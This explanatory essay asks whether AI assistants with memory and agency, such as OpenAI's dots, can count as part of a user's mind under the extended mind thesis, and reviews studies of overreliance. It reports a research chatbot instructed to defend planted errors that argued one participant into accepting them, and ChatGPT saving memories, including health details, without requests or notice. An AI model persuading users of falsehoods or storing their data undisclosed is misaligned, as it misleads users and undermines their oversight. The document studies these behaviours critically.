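# When an AI assistant counts as part of its user's mind, and what that means for oversight

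## What does it mean to say that a tool is part of someone's mind?

In the philosophy of mind, the extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body, such as a notebook or a computer, can literally be parts of a person's mental states or processes. Philosophers who favour a rival view, embedded cognition, agree that the mind depends on outside tools but deny that the tools are parts of it.

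The thesis that a tool can be part of someone's mind dates from Clark and Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998), which opens by asking where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Its examples are mostly simple objects, such as notebooks, slide rules and Scrabble tiles. AI assistants, the language-model products that people now consult and delegate to, are a harder case, if only because they produce replies. Clark has since applied the idea to them in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which starts from the view that humans by nature build hybrid thinking systems, part biological and part not.

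### Inga, Otto and the museum

Inga hears from a friend about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga seems to have believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, as opposed to an occurrent belief, which a person currently has in mind. At any given moment, most of a person's beliefs are standing beliefs.

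Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the entry was available when he needed it and ready to guide what he did. Those same conditions are enough for us to say that Inga, who remembers the address, believes it before she recalls it.

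The natural reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and describes it as still the most common response. He answers that one could equally say Inga believed only that her memory held the address, and formed a belief about the street after consulting it. Nobody talks about her that way, because the extra step explains nothing. Inga uses her memory without having any beliefs about it, and Clark supposes that Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it in the same way. This is a good answer, but it depends heavily on that supposition. The two-step description would fit fairly well a man who wondered, each time he opened his notebook, whether he had copied the address correctly.

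### The argument from equal roles

Clark and Chalmers argue more generally that a piece of information is a belief because of the role it plays in guiding what a person thinks and does. An entry in Otto's notebook plays that role, so its location outside his skin is no reason to deny that it is a belief. They make the same argument about processes. If something in the world works in such a way that people would readily call it part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head, then it is part of a cognitive process even though it happens outside the head. Clark calls this the Parity Principle.

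Under the principle, an opponent has to find a difference between Otto and Inga beyond the fact that his notebook is outside his head and her memory is inside hers. The principle doesn't by itself show that any particular tool is part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers go through the candidate differences. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and doesn't take it into the shower, but Inga's memory is also unavailable when she is asleep or has drunk too much. Looking things up is slow, but remembering is also slow for Lucy, a hypothetical friend of Inga's whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.

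A more serious objection is that Otto gets his address by looking at a page. Clark and Chalmers replied in 1998 that Otto and his notebook form a single system, so information passing between them is not perception. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers concedes that this was something of a stretch, since Otto plainly sees the notebook. He revises the thesis to say that outside things can partly constitute a person's cognitive processes and mental states because the person interacts with them through perception and action. This excludes the much easier case of Diva, who lost the ability to do division through brain damage and regains it through a silicon circuit outside her head, linked directly to her brain. Even prominent critics of the thesis accept that Diva's circuit takes part in her thinking. The dispute is over things that a person has to look at or handle,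 including an AI assistant, which reaches its user through a screen or a speaker. Chalmers considers the idea that the mind ends where perception and action begin to be by far the strongest objection to the thesis, though not a decisive one.

Many English speakers would say that Otto does not know the address until he looks. Clark and Chalmers do not argue about that usage. They claim that the notion of belief *ought* to cover Otto, because a notion that covers him explains more, since the same desire and the same belief then account for both his walk and Inga's. Someone who thinks the differences between remembering and reading matter more to explanation than the similarities can reject this argument.

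### Twin Otto

A belief that lies partly in a notebook can be false, like any other. Clark and Chalmers imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but once wrote down by mistake that the museum is on 51st Street, so he walks there. On their account, Twin Otto believes the museum is on 51st Street while Otto believes it is on 53rd, and since the two men are the same inside, the difference in belief has to come from their notebooks.

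The two Ottos also show how the thesis differs from an older doctrine. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued in the 1970s that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on surroundings and history. In Putnam's kind of example, a person on Earth has beliefs about water, and a twin on another planet has beliefs about a different liquid that looks just like it, yet the two behave identically. The two Ottos, by contrast, go to different streets because their notebooks affect what they do in the present, which is why Clark and Chalmers call their own position *active* externalism.

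The thesis doesn't require a part of the mind to be accurate, which matters a good deal for AI assistants. If the notebook is part of Twin Otto's mind, the wrong address in it is his own false belief, not bad information from a reference book.

### A process is one thing, a belief another

The 1998 article begins with the computer game Tetris and introduces Otto later. In Tetris, shapes fall down a screen and the player turns each one to fit a gap below. Picturing a shape turned through ninety degrees takes the player about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus roughly 200 to select the button. These figures come from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who also found that players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player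 with a neural implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They ask why the button's work shouldn't count as thinking if the implant's does, since the computation has the same structure.

The extended part of the Tetris player's mind is a process that lasts about as long as the shape takes to turn. Otto's case is different in kind. Farkas (2019) points out in *Extended mental features* that the Tetris player is consciously solving a problem while looking at the screen, whereas Otto's belief is a standing state outside the stream of consciousness. He is supposed to have it even while the notebook is shut in his pocket.

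People often confuse the claim that someone's mental processes can extend into a tool with the claim that her mental states, such as beliefs, can. One can be true without the other, and Chalmers notes that neither obviously implies the other. The philosopher Gertler treats them as separate components of the 1998 argument and finds the one about beliefs more contentious. A calculator that someone keeps clipped to her belt and uses constantly might be part of how she works things out without storing any of her beliefs.

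The same distinction applies to the use of an AI assistant. When someone works out a budget in a long exchange with an assistant, the exchange may count as an extended process. If the assistant also stores her sister's address, which she has never bothered to learn, the stored address may count as an extended belief. An argument that settles one of these cases does not necessarily settle the other.

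### The four features of Otto's case

Not everything a person could look up is something the person believes. To say what sets Otto apart from someone with a library card, Clark and Chalmers list four features of his case, in this order:

1. Constancy: where the information in the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. Accessibility: the information is available to him directly and without difficulty.
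3. Automatic endorsement: on retrieving the information, he accepts it without scrutiny.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable" whether a belief must have been consciously endorsed in the past, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously accepting them. But they say that constancy, accessibility and automatic endorsement "certainly play a crucial role".

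Clark later restates the conditions as three, leaving out past endorsement and explaining automatic endorsement more fully. A person should not usually scrutinize what the tool delivers as she would other people's opinions, and should trust it about as much as a clear memory. Otto's notebook meets the conditions, and the Tetris player's implant would too. A book in his home library does not. Google on a mobile phone does not meet the endorsement condition, because people did not, at least when Clark was writing, trust search results as they trust their own memories.

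Leaving out past endorsement makes it harder to answer a standard complaint against the thesis, "cognitive bloat", which is the worry that it implies people believe everything on Google. Chalmers answers that requiring endorsement on retrieval reduces the bloat, that requiring past endorsement might reduce it further, and that defenders can accept whatever remains as a surprising truth. Without past endorsement, the thesis has to rely mostly on automatic endorsement to avoid counting the web's contents as a person's beliefs, and this would rule out little for someone who trusted the web completely.

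Clark and Chalmers say that the notion of belief gradually applies less well as these features drop away. Someone who rarely acts without her Filofax (a ring-bound personal organiser) resembles Otto, but if she often answers "I don't know" without opening it, its contents are less clearly among her beliefs. In intermediate cases, there may be no fact of the matter, or the answer may depend on the standards being used when someone asks. Other people can also hold some of a person's beliefs, at least in principle. A partner in an unusually interdependent couple might do so, and so might a secretary or an accountant, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility.

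In their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers said the Internet would probably fail several of their criteria for being part of a user's mind, unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Such users are no longer unusual. According to Chalmers, the philosopher Ned Block likes to joke that their thesis that tools can be part of the mind was false when they wrote it in 1995 but has since become true because of smartphones.

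### AI assistants in late 2026

An AI assistant is a language-model product that a person consults or delegates to, often with stored memory and the power to act in other software. Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026 and opened to $20-a-month ChatGPT subscribers in December, are typical of the current generation. Depending on which accounts the user connects, they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's Muse is the best-known competitor. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot has its own computer and keeps working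 between conversations, and that the user decides what it may do alone and can pause it at any time. A dot also starts out with whatever ChatGPT has in memory about the user. When that memory first appeared, in 2024, it consisted mainly of things users had asked ChatGPT to remember. Now a background process compiles it from past chats without being asked and updates it over time, for example by changing a coming trip to Singapore to a past one, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Answers can also draw on uploaded files and a connected Gmail account, and users can see some of the context behind an answer and correct or delete outdated memories, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported.

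### Two puzzles

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, has a section headed "Dots are an extension of you" and another headed "You're always in control". These headings are marketing and need not be read as philosophical claims. Read literally, though, they are in tension, because control usually takes two parties, one to give orders and one to carry them out.

Three terms from AI safety make the difficulty easier to state. Overreliance is relying on an AI system more than its reliability warrants. A principal is the party an agent acts for and takes instructions from. Oversight is checking what an AI system does, with the power to correct or stop it.

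Otto's notebook counts as part of his memory partly because he automatically endorses what he reads in it. But when someone automatically accepts an AI assistant's answers and acts on them, it looks a lot like overreliance. If these are the same habit, an assistant can become part of a person's mind only through a habit that the person would do well to break.

The other puzzle is about oversight. Ordinarily, the user is the principal and the assistant is an agent whose work the user checks. If the assistant is part of the user, it is unclear whose instructions it follows, who is left to check its output, and who may inspect or change it. On the last question, Clark and Chalmers suggested in 1998 that interfering with someone's surroundings might in some cases matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Otto has little to fear from such interference, because only he writes in his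 notebook. But OpenAI can change how a user's dot works. Forlini reports that in November 2026 the company began sending some of the dots' tasks to different underlying models, which need less computing power.

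## Which of the conditions does everyday use of an assistant meet?

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers made an exception for Internet users with unusual reliance, skill and trust. Skill matters much less now, since anyone who can type a question can use an AI assistant. Reliance is mostly a matter of how constantly people use an assistant, and surveys give some idea of this by counting how often people ask it questions. The surveys are little help in judging trust, because they don't count how often people check the answers.

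### Constancy

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), up substantially from the summer of 2024. The real growth is probably larger, because the earlier survey asked whether people had ever used one. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), a chart from the same February survey, shows that 51% of adults don't use chatbots, 25% use them several times a week or less, 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day, and 4% almost constantly. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 34% among people aged 30 to 49 and 7% among those 65 and over.

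Heavily reliant users are no longer rare. If using a chatbot several times a day counts as heavy use, roughly one American adult in six is a heavy user, or about a third of those who use chatbots at all. Usage records from other countries suggest that the typical user turns to them less often. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Even after they excluded the lightest users, the median user had held only 75 conversations in total by February 2026, and a quarter had held more than 208. Otto would presumably consult his notebook 75 times in a week or two.

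Frequency of use is only a rough guide to constancy, which depends on the share of relevant occasions when a person consults the tool. Someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day may still make most of her decisions without it. But a person who uses it only twice a week meets the condition for spreadsheet formulas if she never writes one without it. Clark and Chalmers accept narrow domains like this. They suggest that the waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might hold her beliefs about her favourite meals. He presumably holds none of her other beliefs.

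What people use assistants for therefore matters. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, 42% of employed Americans use chatbots to search for information and 38% use them for tasks at work. Searches are often one-off, but tasks at work recur, so a person who does the same task with an assistant every week is more likely to meet the constancy condition than one who asks it a hundred unrelated questions.

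Some people rely on an assistant because they have few alternatives, as Otto does. About 21% of the conversations that Zaman and Hoque analysed contained personal health information, and Zaman and Hoque suggest that many users in these countries turn to ChatGPT because doctors are scarce or expensive. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) quote an entry from one user's ChatGPT memory, which says that the user relies heavily on its advice because they lack money and quick access to doctors. Although this is a single case, it is the kind that the 1998 exception describes.

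Clark and Chalmers also mention that constancy could be read as purely dispositional, depending on what a person *would* do and not on what she has done so far. On that reading, someone could meet the condition on her first day with a new assistant, and usage records would be only indirect evidence of whether she meets it.

### Accessibility

Otto's information is written in his notebook, so he has it whenever he has the notebook. But Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, points out that a person who carries a phone is not carrying the online information she reaches with it, and that a disconnected phone can no longer guide what she thinks and does. She needs access to the information, and having the phone doesn't guarantee that. Smart adds that people can often reach the same information from a desktop browser, a phone app or a wearable device, so it makes little sense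 to require one particular device to be always at hand.

An assistant does well on this test most of the time, because it works on most devices and answers within seconds. It fails when the user's connection drops or the provider has an outage, but Clark and Chalmers allow for occasional disconnection and see a problem only if the information is often unavailable when it would be useful. An outage of an hour or two a month is no worse than Otto being unable to read his notebook in the shower.

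Usage limits are more awkward because they tend to cut a user off when she needs the assistant most. Providers commonly cap how much a person can ask in a given period, especially on free and cheap plans, and she reaches the cap when she has been asking a lot. Otto can't use his notebook in the shower, but when he showers has nothing to do with how badly he needs an address. A user on a more expensive plan may never reach a cap so, oddly, whether an assistant could be part of someone's mind may depend partly on her subscription.

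Accessibility can also fail less visibly, when information is stored but a search doesn't find it. For *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot called Digital Andy, which answers questions in the manner of Andy Clark using a database of 58 of his publications. They split the publications into pieces, and the software searches for the pieces closest in meaning to each question. Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the pieces were single paragraphs. But when they split the same publications into whole sections, the search failed to find any section that mentioned Lolo, so the chatbot lacked the information that Clark had a cat.

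An assistant that searches someone's notes can miss things and still give her a fluent answer, with no sign that there was more to find. Otto can at least leaf through his notebook if he remembers writing something down. Clark and Chalmers say that if Inga's friend Lucy had to struggle to retrieve the museum's address, with mixed results, they would hesitate to credit her with the belief. An assistant's results can be mixed without any struggle, which is arguably worse, because someone who struggles at least knows that something is wrong.

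### Past endorsement

Past endorsement requires that the user accepted the information earlier and that it was stored *because* they accepted it. The kinds of information an assistant draws on differ greatly in how well they meet this condition.

The model's general knowledge fails the condition that information be available because the user accepted it. She accepted almost none of it beforehand, and where she did (she may have learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia), her acceptance is not why the model can produce it. Old conversations are little better, because her chat history keeps the answers she read and rejected along with those she believed.

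The user's own files come closest to Otto's notebook. If she wrote a note because she believed it, and the assistant later finds it for her, the note meets both parts of the condition. A connected email account mostly doesn't meet the condition, because other people wrote much of what is in it.

The memories that an assistant stores about its user are the difficult case. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memory entries in ChatGPT records donated by 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe. They searched the user's message before each entry for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory" and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had saved the rest without an explicit request. Zaman and Hoque ran a similar test on 7,051 entries from 766 users, allowing for misspellings and for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and found that 95.36% of the entries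 followed no command. The close agreement between such different groups of users is reassuring, but both tests look for particular words and would miss a user who hinted that ChatGPT should keep something.

A user may have endorsed an entry she didn't write. Suppose she mentions that she is vegetarian and ChatGPT saves the fact. She accepted it when she said it, and the entry exists because she said it, so the entry arguably meets the condition even though she never asked for it. Whether other entries meet it depends largely on how closely they match what users say. Dash and colleagues had another language model compare each entry with the user's whole history. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased from the user's own words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded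 that the user likes Nirvana, which is a sensible guess but not something the user had said. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files, which the rating model couldn't see. The paper's headline figure of 84% measures overlap in wording, which is weaker evidence because most of the words in a short entry will turn up somewhere in a long history.

Even a faithful entry may record something that the user accepted only for the moment. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT turned passing complaints into lasting traits. When a user asked about a cough and a fever, it recorded that she has a persistent cough, though she had believed only that she had a cough that day. Users may also not know that an entry exists. When Zaman and Hoque tried the memory feature themselves, ChatGPT did not always notify them that it had updated its memory. Users who had read OpenAI's documentation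 also had some reason to think that ChatGPT held no health information about them, because it said that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless asked. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants.

A more basic difference is that Otto's notebook entry about the museum is for Otto to read, while ChatGPT's entries are mostly facts about the user, written in the third person for the model to read. About half of the entries studied by Dash and colleagues described the user's psychology, most often wishes and goals. One example was a fear of failure in career decisions. People don't normally need to look up their own fears. Similarly, a doctor's file on Otto could be accurate and come entirely from what he told the doctor without being part of his memory.

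Some entries work more like the ones in Otto's notebook. In one of OpenAI's examples, a photographer asks what to buy for underwater flash photography, and ChatGPT fills in the exact models of camera, housing and flash from earlier chats. If the photographer has stopped keeping track of the model numbers, ChatGPT's memory does roughly what the notebook does for Otto, although she may never look at the entry.

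Both studies cover the older list of saved memories. OpenAI now gives users a summary that they can read and correct. According to Zaman and Hoque, by September 2026 users had to switch back to the old list to see individual entries, and the data that users can export no longer seemed to include them. So either study would be hard to repeat now.

A user can meet the condition late by reviewing the summary. If she reads it, corrects two mistakes and leaves the rest, she has consciously accepted the rest, and it stays there partly because she let it. This works only for people who open the page, and only for the highlights it shows.

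A defender of the thesis could object that this holds the assistant to a higher standard than the brain. Inga never consciously approved most of what she remembers, and her brain updates her memories without her approval, much as ChatGPT updates what it has saved about a user. If the past-endorsement condition is strict enough to exclude memories that a system writes unasked, it may also exclude many of hers. But dropping the condition would bring back the worry about cognitive bloat, because the model's general knowledge, which a heavy user consults constantly and easily, could then count as part of that user's mind.

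### Who does the looking up?

The main question in *ChatGPT, extended* is whether Digital Andy is itself an extended system, meaning that the database extends the language model in the way that the notebook extends Otto. The question is not about the person using the model. Smart and colleagues discuss two obstacles, which they call the redundancy problem and the agency problem.

The redundancy problem is that the model may already have the information. Without the database, and with its usual instructions, the model answered the question "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. When the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, still without the database, it identified Otto correctly, so its training data presumably included Clark's work. Otto, by contrast, is supposed to have no memory of the museum's address. Smart and colleagues do not think this difference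 matters much. They imagine Inga using a notebook just as Otto does, although she could have remembered the address, and see no reason to treat her notebook differently from his. Similarly, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper might have been able to do it in her head. Redundancy would be a problem only if the model ignored the search results, which seems unlikely because its answers were generally better with the database than without.

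The agency problem is harder. Otto himself decides to open his notebook. In Digital Andy, a separate app takes the user's question, searches the database, adds the results to the prompt, sends it to the model and collects the reply. The model only processes what the app sends it, so one could equally well say that the model is part of the app's extended processing. The paper concludes on these grounds that Digital Andy is not an extended system. This conclusion is Smart's, and the paper's three authors don't all agree on how much the agency problem matters. The objection doesn't apply to some newer models, which start a search themselves when they are likely to answer badly without one.

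Both problems look different if the subject is the user. A user who asks for something she could have remembered is like Inga with a notebook, so redundancy in her own head is harmless. Redundancy in the assistant is a problem because she may not be able to tell which source an answer came from. Suppose she asks what dose of a medicine she agreed on with her doctor, and the answer is in her notes. The assistant might give the dose from her notes or the usual dose from its general knowledge, and the two replies could read exactly the same. Only the dose in her notes is something she accepted earlier. Otto doesn't have this problem, because his notebook contains only what he put in it. ChatGPT displays the context behind an answer, which helps a user who looks at it.

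An ordinary user of an assistant meets the agency condition better than Digital Andy does. She asks the question, gets the answer and acts on it, as Otto does with his notebook. Smart and colleagues also consider a case in which a man called George looks things up for Otto. They allow that Otto might still have the belief if George is responding to a request or watching Otto closely enough to anticipate what he needs to know. An assistant that checks its user's calendar unasked and reminds her of an appointment is a lot like George.

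OpenAI's Dots go further, because they can act on what they find. In the television refund case, the information guides what the dot does, and the user may first hear of it when she has to approve the request. In the standard cases of extension, as Smart and colleagues describe them, the person starts the process and it then affects what she does. When a dot buys something unprompted, within limits its user set months ago, she hasn't directly started the process and it doesn't directly affect what she does. So letting the assistant act on its own initiative solves the agency problem for the model but creates one for the user. The more an assistant starts its own searches and actions, the stronger the case that it is an extended system, but the weaker the case that it extends its user.

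### A proposed extra condition

Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, argues that the existing conditions are not enough for tools as active as AI systems. A tool could meet all three of Clark's conditions when someone starts to rely on it and stop meeting them later. Otto's notebook is unlikely to do this by itself, but an AI system may come to pursue something other than what its user meant. It may also gradually change what the user wants, as music recommendations can change people's tastes even when nobody designed them to. Oliveira therefore proposes maintainability as a fourth condition. The person must keep judging whether the tool still meets the other three, and must be able to expel it if it doesn't. This requires the tool to be subordinate to the person and to have an off switch from the start. Oliveira acknowledges that the condition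 is only partly new, since Clark and Chalmers seem to have assumed it.

Today's assistants do well on the condition that users can switch them off. Users can pause a dot, delete memories or turn memory off altogether. In the study by Zaman and Hoque, 291 of the 1,057 users had no memory entries, and the researchers suggest that some of them may have disabled the feature. The condition that users keep judging the tool is much harder to meet. By default the user sees a summary instead of the entries, she cannot directly see what the background process has changed, and the provider can replace the underlying model.

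Maintainability seems too demanding as a test of what belongs to a mind, though. Inga can't expel her biological memory, and she doesn't regularly assess whether she should keep relying on it, so her own brain would fail the condition if it applied to everything. If it applies only to things outside the head, it needs some justification beyond their location. Maintainability also appears to conflict with automatic endorsement, since a person who is always evaluating a tool is hardly accepting its output without scrutiny. The conflict is milder if she evaluates the tool from time to time and accepts its individual answers as they come.

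Maintainability makes more sense as advice about which tools to make part of one's mind. Oliveira also advises people not to couple themselves with AI systems until they understand those systems better.

### Four everyday uses

The table applies constancy, accessibility and past endorsement to four things that a person might do with an assistant.

| Use | Constancy | Accessibility | Past endorsement |
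|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for something in her saved personal notes | Met, if she rarely acts on such matters without asking | Usually met, but a search can miss a note | Met for notes she wrote herself; doubtful for memories the system wrote |
| Having it draft an email | Met, if she rarely writes that kind of email without it | Met, apart from outages and usage limits | Not met for the draft, which is new; facts taken from her notes may meet it |
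| Asking a one-off legal question | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Letting an agent book and buy for her | Unclear, because the agent acts and she may not consult it | Partly met: she can ask, but the agent can use the information without her seeing it | Met for preferences she gave it; not met for its choices |

The user's saved notes meet the conditions most clearly, and they depend least on AI to do so. The same notes in an ordinary notes app would meet the condition of past endorsement equally well, and the user could scroll through them. The assistant makes them quicker to consult, but it may miss a note or mix it with something from elsewhere.

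The draft does not meet the past-endorsement condition, but this may not matter much. Clark and Chalmers wrote their conditions to identify when stored information is a belief, and a draft is better understood as part of a thinking process. They mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. A person who questions a draft, cuts half of it and discovers what she wanted to say is doing something similar. Someone who asks for an email and sends it unchanged has done much less of the thinking, and it is less clear that she has a thinking process for the assistant to be part of.

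Clark and Chalmers say that if Otto had consulted a guidebook as a one-off, we would be much less likely to credit him with a standing belief about the museum. The legal question is similar. Someone who asks an assistant whether her landlord can keep her deposit may well believe the answer once she has read it, as she might believe a lawyer, but she did not believe it beforehand.

The answer differs for the booking agent's stored preferences and its choice of flight. The user may have told it long ago that she likes aisle seats and won't fly before eight in the morning, and these preferences could be part of her mind as much as the entries in Otto's notebook are part of his. But she doesn't know which flight the agent has picked until the confirmation arrives.

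## How often do users accept an assistant's output without checking it?

Constancy, accessibility and past endorsement depend on how a person uses a tool over months and what she keeps in it, but automatic endorsement depends on whether she questions an answer in the few seconds after it appears. When Otto reads "53rd Street" in his notebook and sets off, someone watching him couldn't tell whether he had paused to wonder if the entry was right.

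Researchers can easily count how often people use an AI assistant's answers, but not how often they use them unchecked, because someone who uses a correct answer may have checked it first. Some researchers have therefore planted errors in an assistant's answers to see who catches them. If people accept wrong answers almost as often as right ones, either they aren't checking or their checks don't work.

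### Puzzles and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes a little thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

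Participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey as much or as little as they liked before typing in their answers. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. The model's age matters little because Shaw and Nave scripted the answers.

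In the first experiment, 359 participants worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, 238 with access to the chatbot and 121 alone. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The second figure overstates how gullible people were, because many people reach the chatbot's wrong answers unaided. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. If an unopened chatbot made no difference, people missed a puzzle they would otherwise have solved about 27% of the time when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. That is roughly a third of the cases in which they followed a wrong answer. In the other cases,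 they may simply have agreed with it.

Shaw and Nave then varied the conditions. In one experiment, with 485 participants, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In another, with 450, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot gave its answer.

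| Condition | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Time experiment, no limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Time experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Reward experiment, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Reward experiment, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people without time pressure or rewards were only 6 to 13 percentage points more likely to follow the assistant's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. People given 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit had made them less selective.

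People in the reward condition became better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, although the puzzles were no easier for them than for anyone else. Many people in the other group could presumably have caught the same errors but didn't try, which is close to what Clark and Chalmers mean by accepting something without scrutiny. The feedback in the reward condition also let people discover that the chatbot was often wrong, so we can't separate the effect of that discovery from the effect of the money. Even with both money and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

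People varied widely around these averages. In the time experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chatbot once or not at all, and they did about as well as people who had no chatbot. Among the others, those with no time limit solved 80.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. Across all the experiments, the chatbot swayed people more if they said they trusted AI, and less if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed thinking hard.

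Shaw and Nave call adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about it. They report that people surrendered in 73.2% of the cases where they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. But they counted every wrong answer that a participant adopted as surrender, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

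How strictly people check their own thinking also matters, because the endorsement condition requires only about as much trust as people give a clear memory. The Cognitive Reflection Test exists because people so often go with their own first thought, and participants working alone got more than half of these puzzles wrong. Many who accepted the chatbot's answer too readily might have accepted their own just as readily.

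### Doubting an answer and accepting it anyway

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what people do before they accept an error. They logged the scrolling, clicking, typing and pasting of 77 people from two universities who worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked fifteen items by how much they would help someone survive on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers for each task, such as false admission prices for the trip and a survival ranking that listed matches as useful on the airless moon. They also instructed the chatbot to defend these errors if questioned.

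The study describes patterns of behaviour more than overall rates of acceptance. In the trip-planning task, people whose plans contained many of the errors tended to paste long passages five or six times a minute without editing them. Those whose plans contained few errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text. In the article task, people who read carefully at the start tended to have fewer errors in their summaries. One participant who relied heavily on the chatbot checked its summary, but not closely enough to find small changes of fact, and reported that "after a rough review" it was "basically consistent with the article".

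Users sometimes accept an assistant's error even after checking it. Among nine people ranking survival items, one pattern was to pause, ask the chatbot follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and then accept its ranking. One participant described arguing with the chatbot about their disagreements and said that "it convinced me". That is a bad outcome, but the acceptance wasn't automatic, because the participant had scrutinised the answer first. Shaw and Nave would have counted it as surrender, so their figures probably overstate how much of the acceptance was automatic, though nobody has measured by how much.

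The study's design also encouraged participants to accept the chatbot's output. Liu and colleagues told them to complete the tasks with the chatbot, gave them 15 minutes per task, and warned that they might reduce the pay of anyone who didn't take the experiment seriously. Someone who pastes a whole itinerary under those conditions may be trying to save time. The researchers inferred what participants were thinking from how they scrolled and typed, and compared this with the descriptions participants wrote of their strategies after each task. Some of those descriptions were vague.

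### Checking in ordinary conversations

Nobody plants errors in ordinary use, so researchers have to look for signs that users are checking. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January, using a Claude model to decide whether each contained certain behaviours. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations, questioned reasoning that didn't hold up in 15.8%, and pointed out that Claude might be missing context in 20.3%. They built on or refined an earlier answer in 85.7%, so they were much more likely to develop Claude's output than to check whether it was true.

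Users checked less often when Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or a program. They checked facts in 5.5% of those conversations, compared with 9.2% of the others, and questioned Claude's reasoning in 13.0%, compared with 16.2%. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. It also mentions a less worrying explanation, that users can test a program by running it.

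The figures measure how often people check an assistant's output by talking to it, which may be one of the less common ways to check factual claims. They don't show that 91% of conversations go unchecked, because a user may look something up in another window, or already know enough to see that the answer is right, without saying so in the conversation. Many conversations also contain nothing that needs checking, such as a request for a funnier birthday message.

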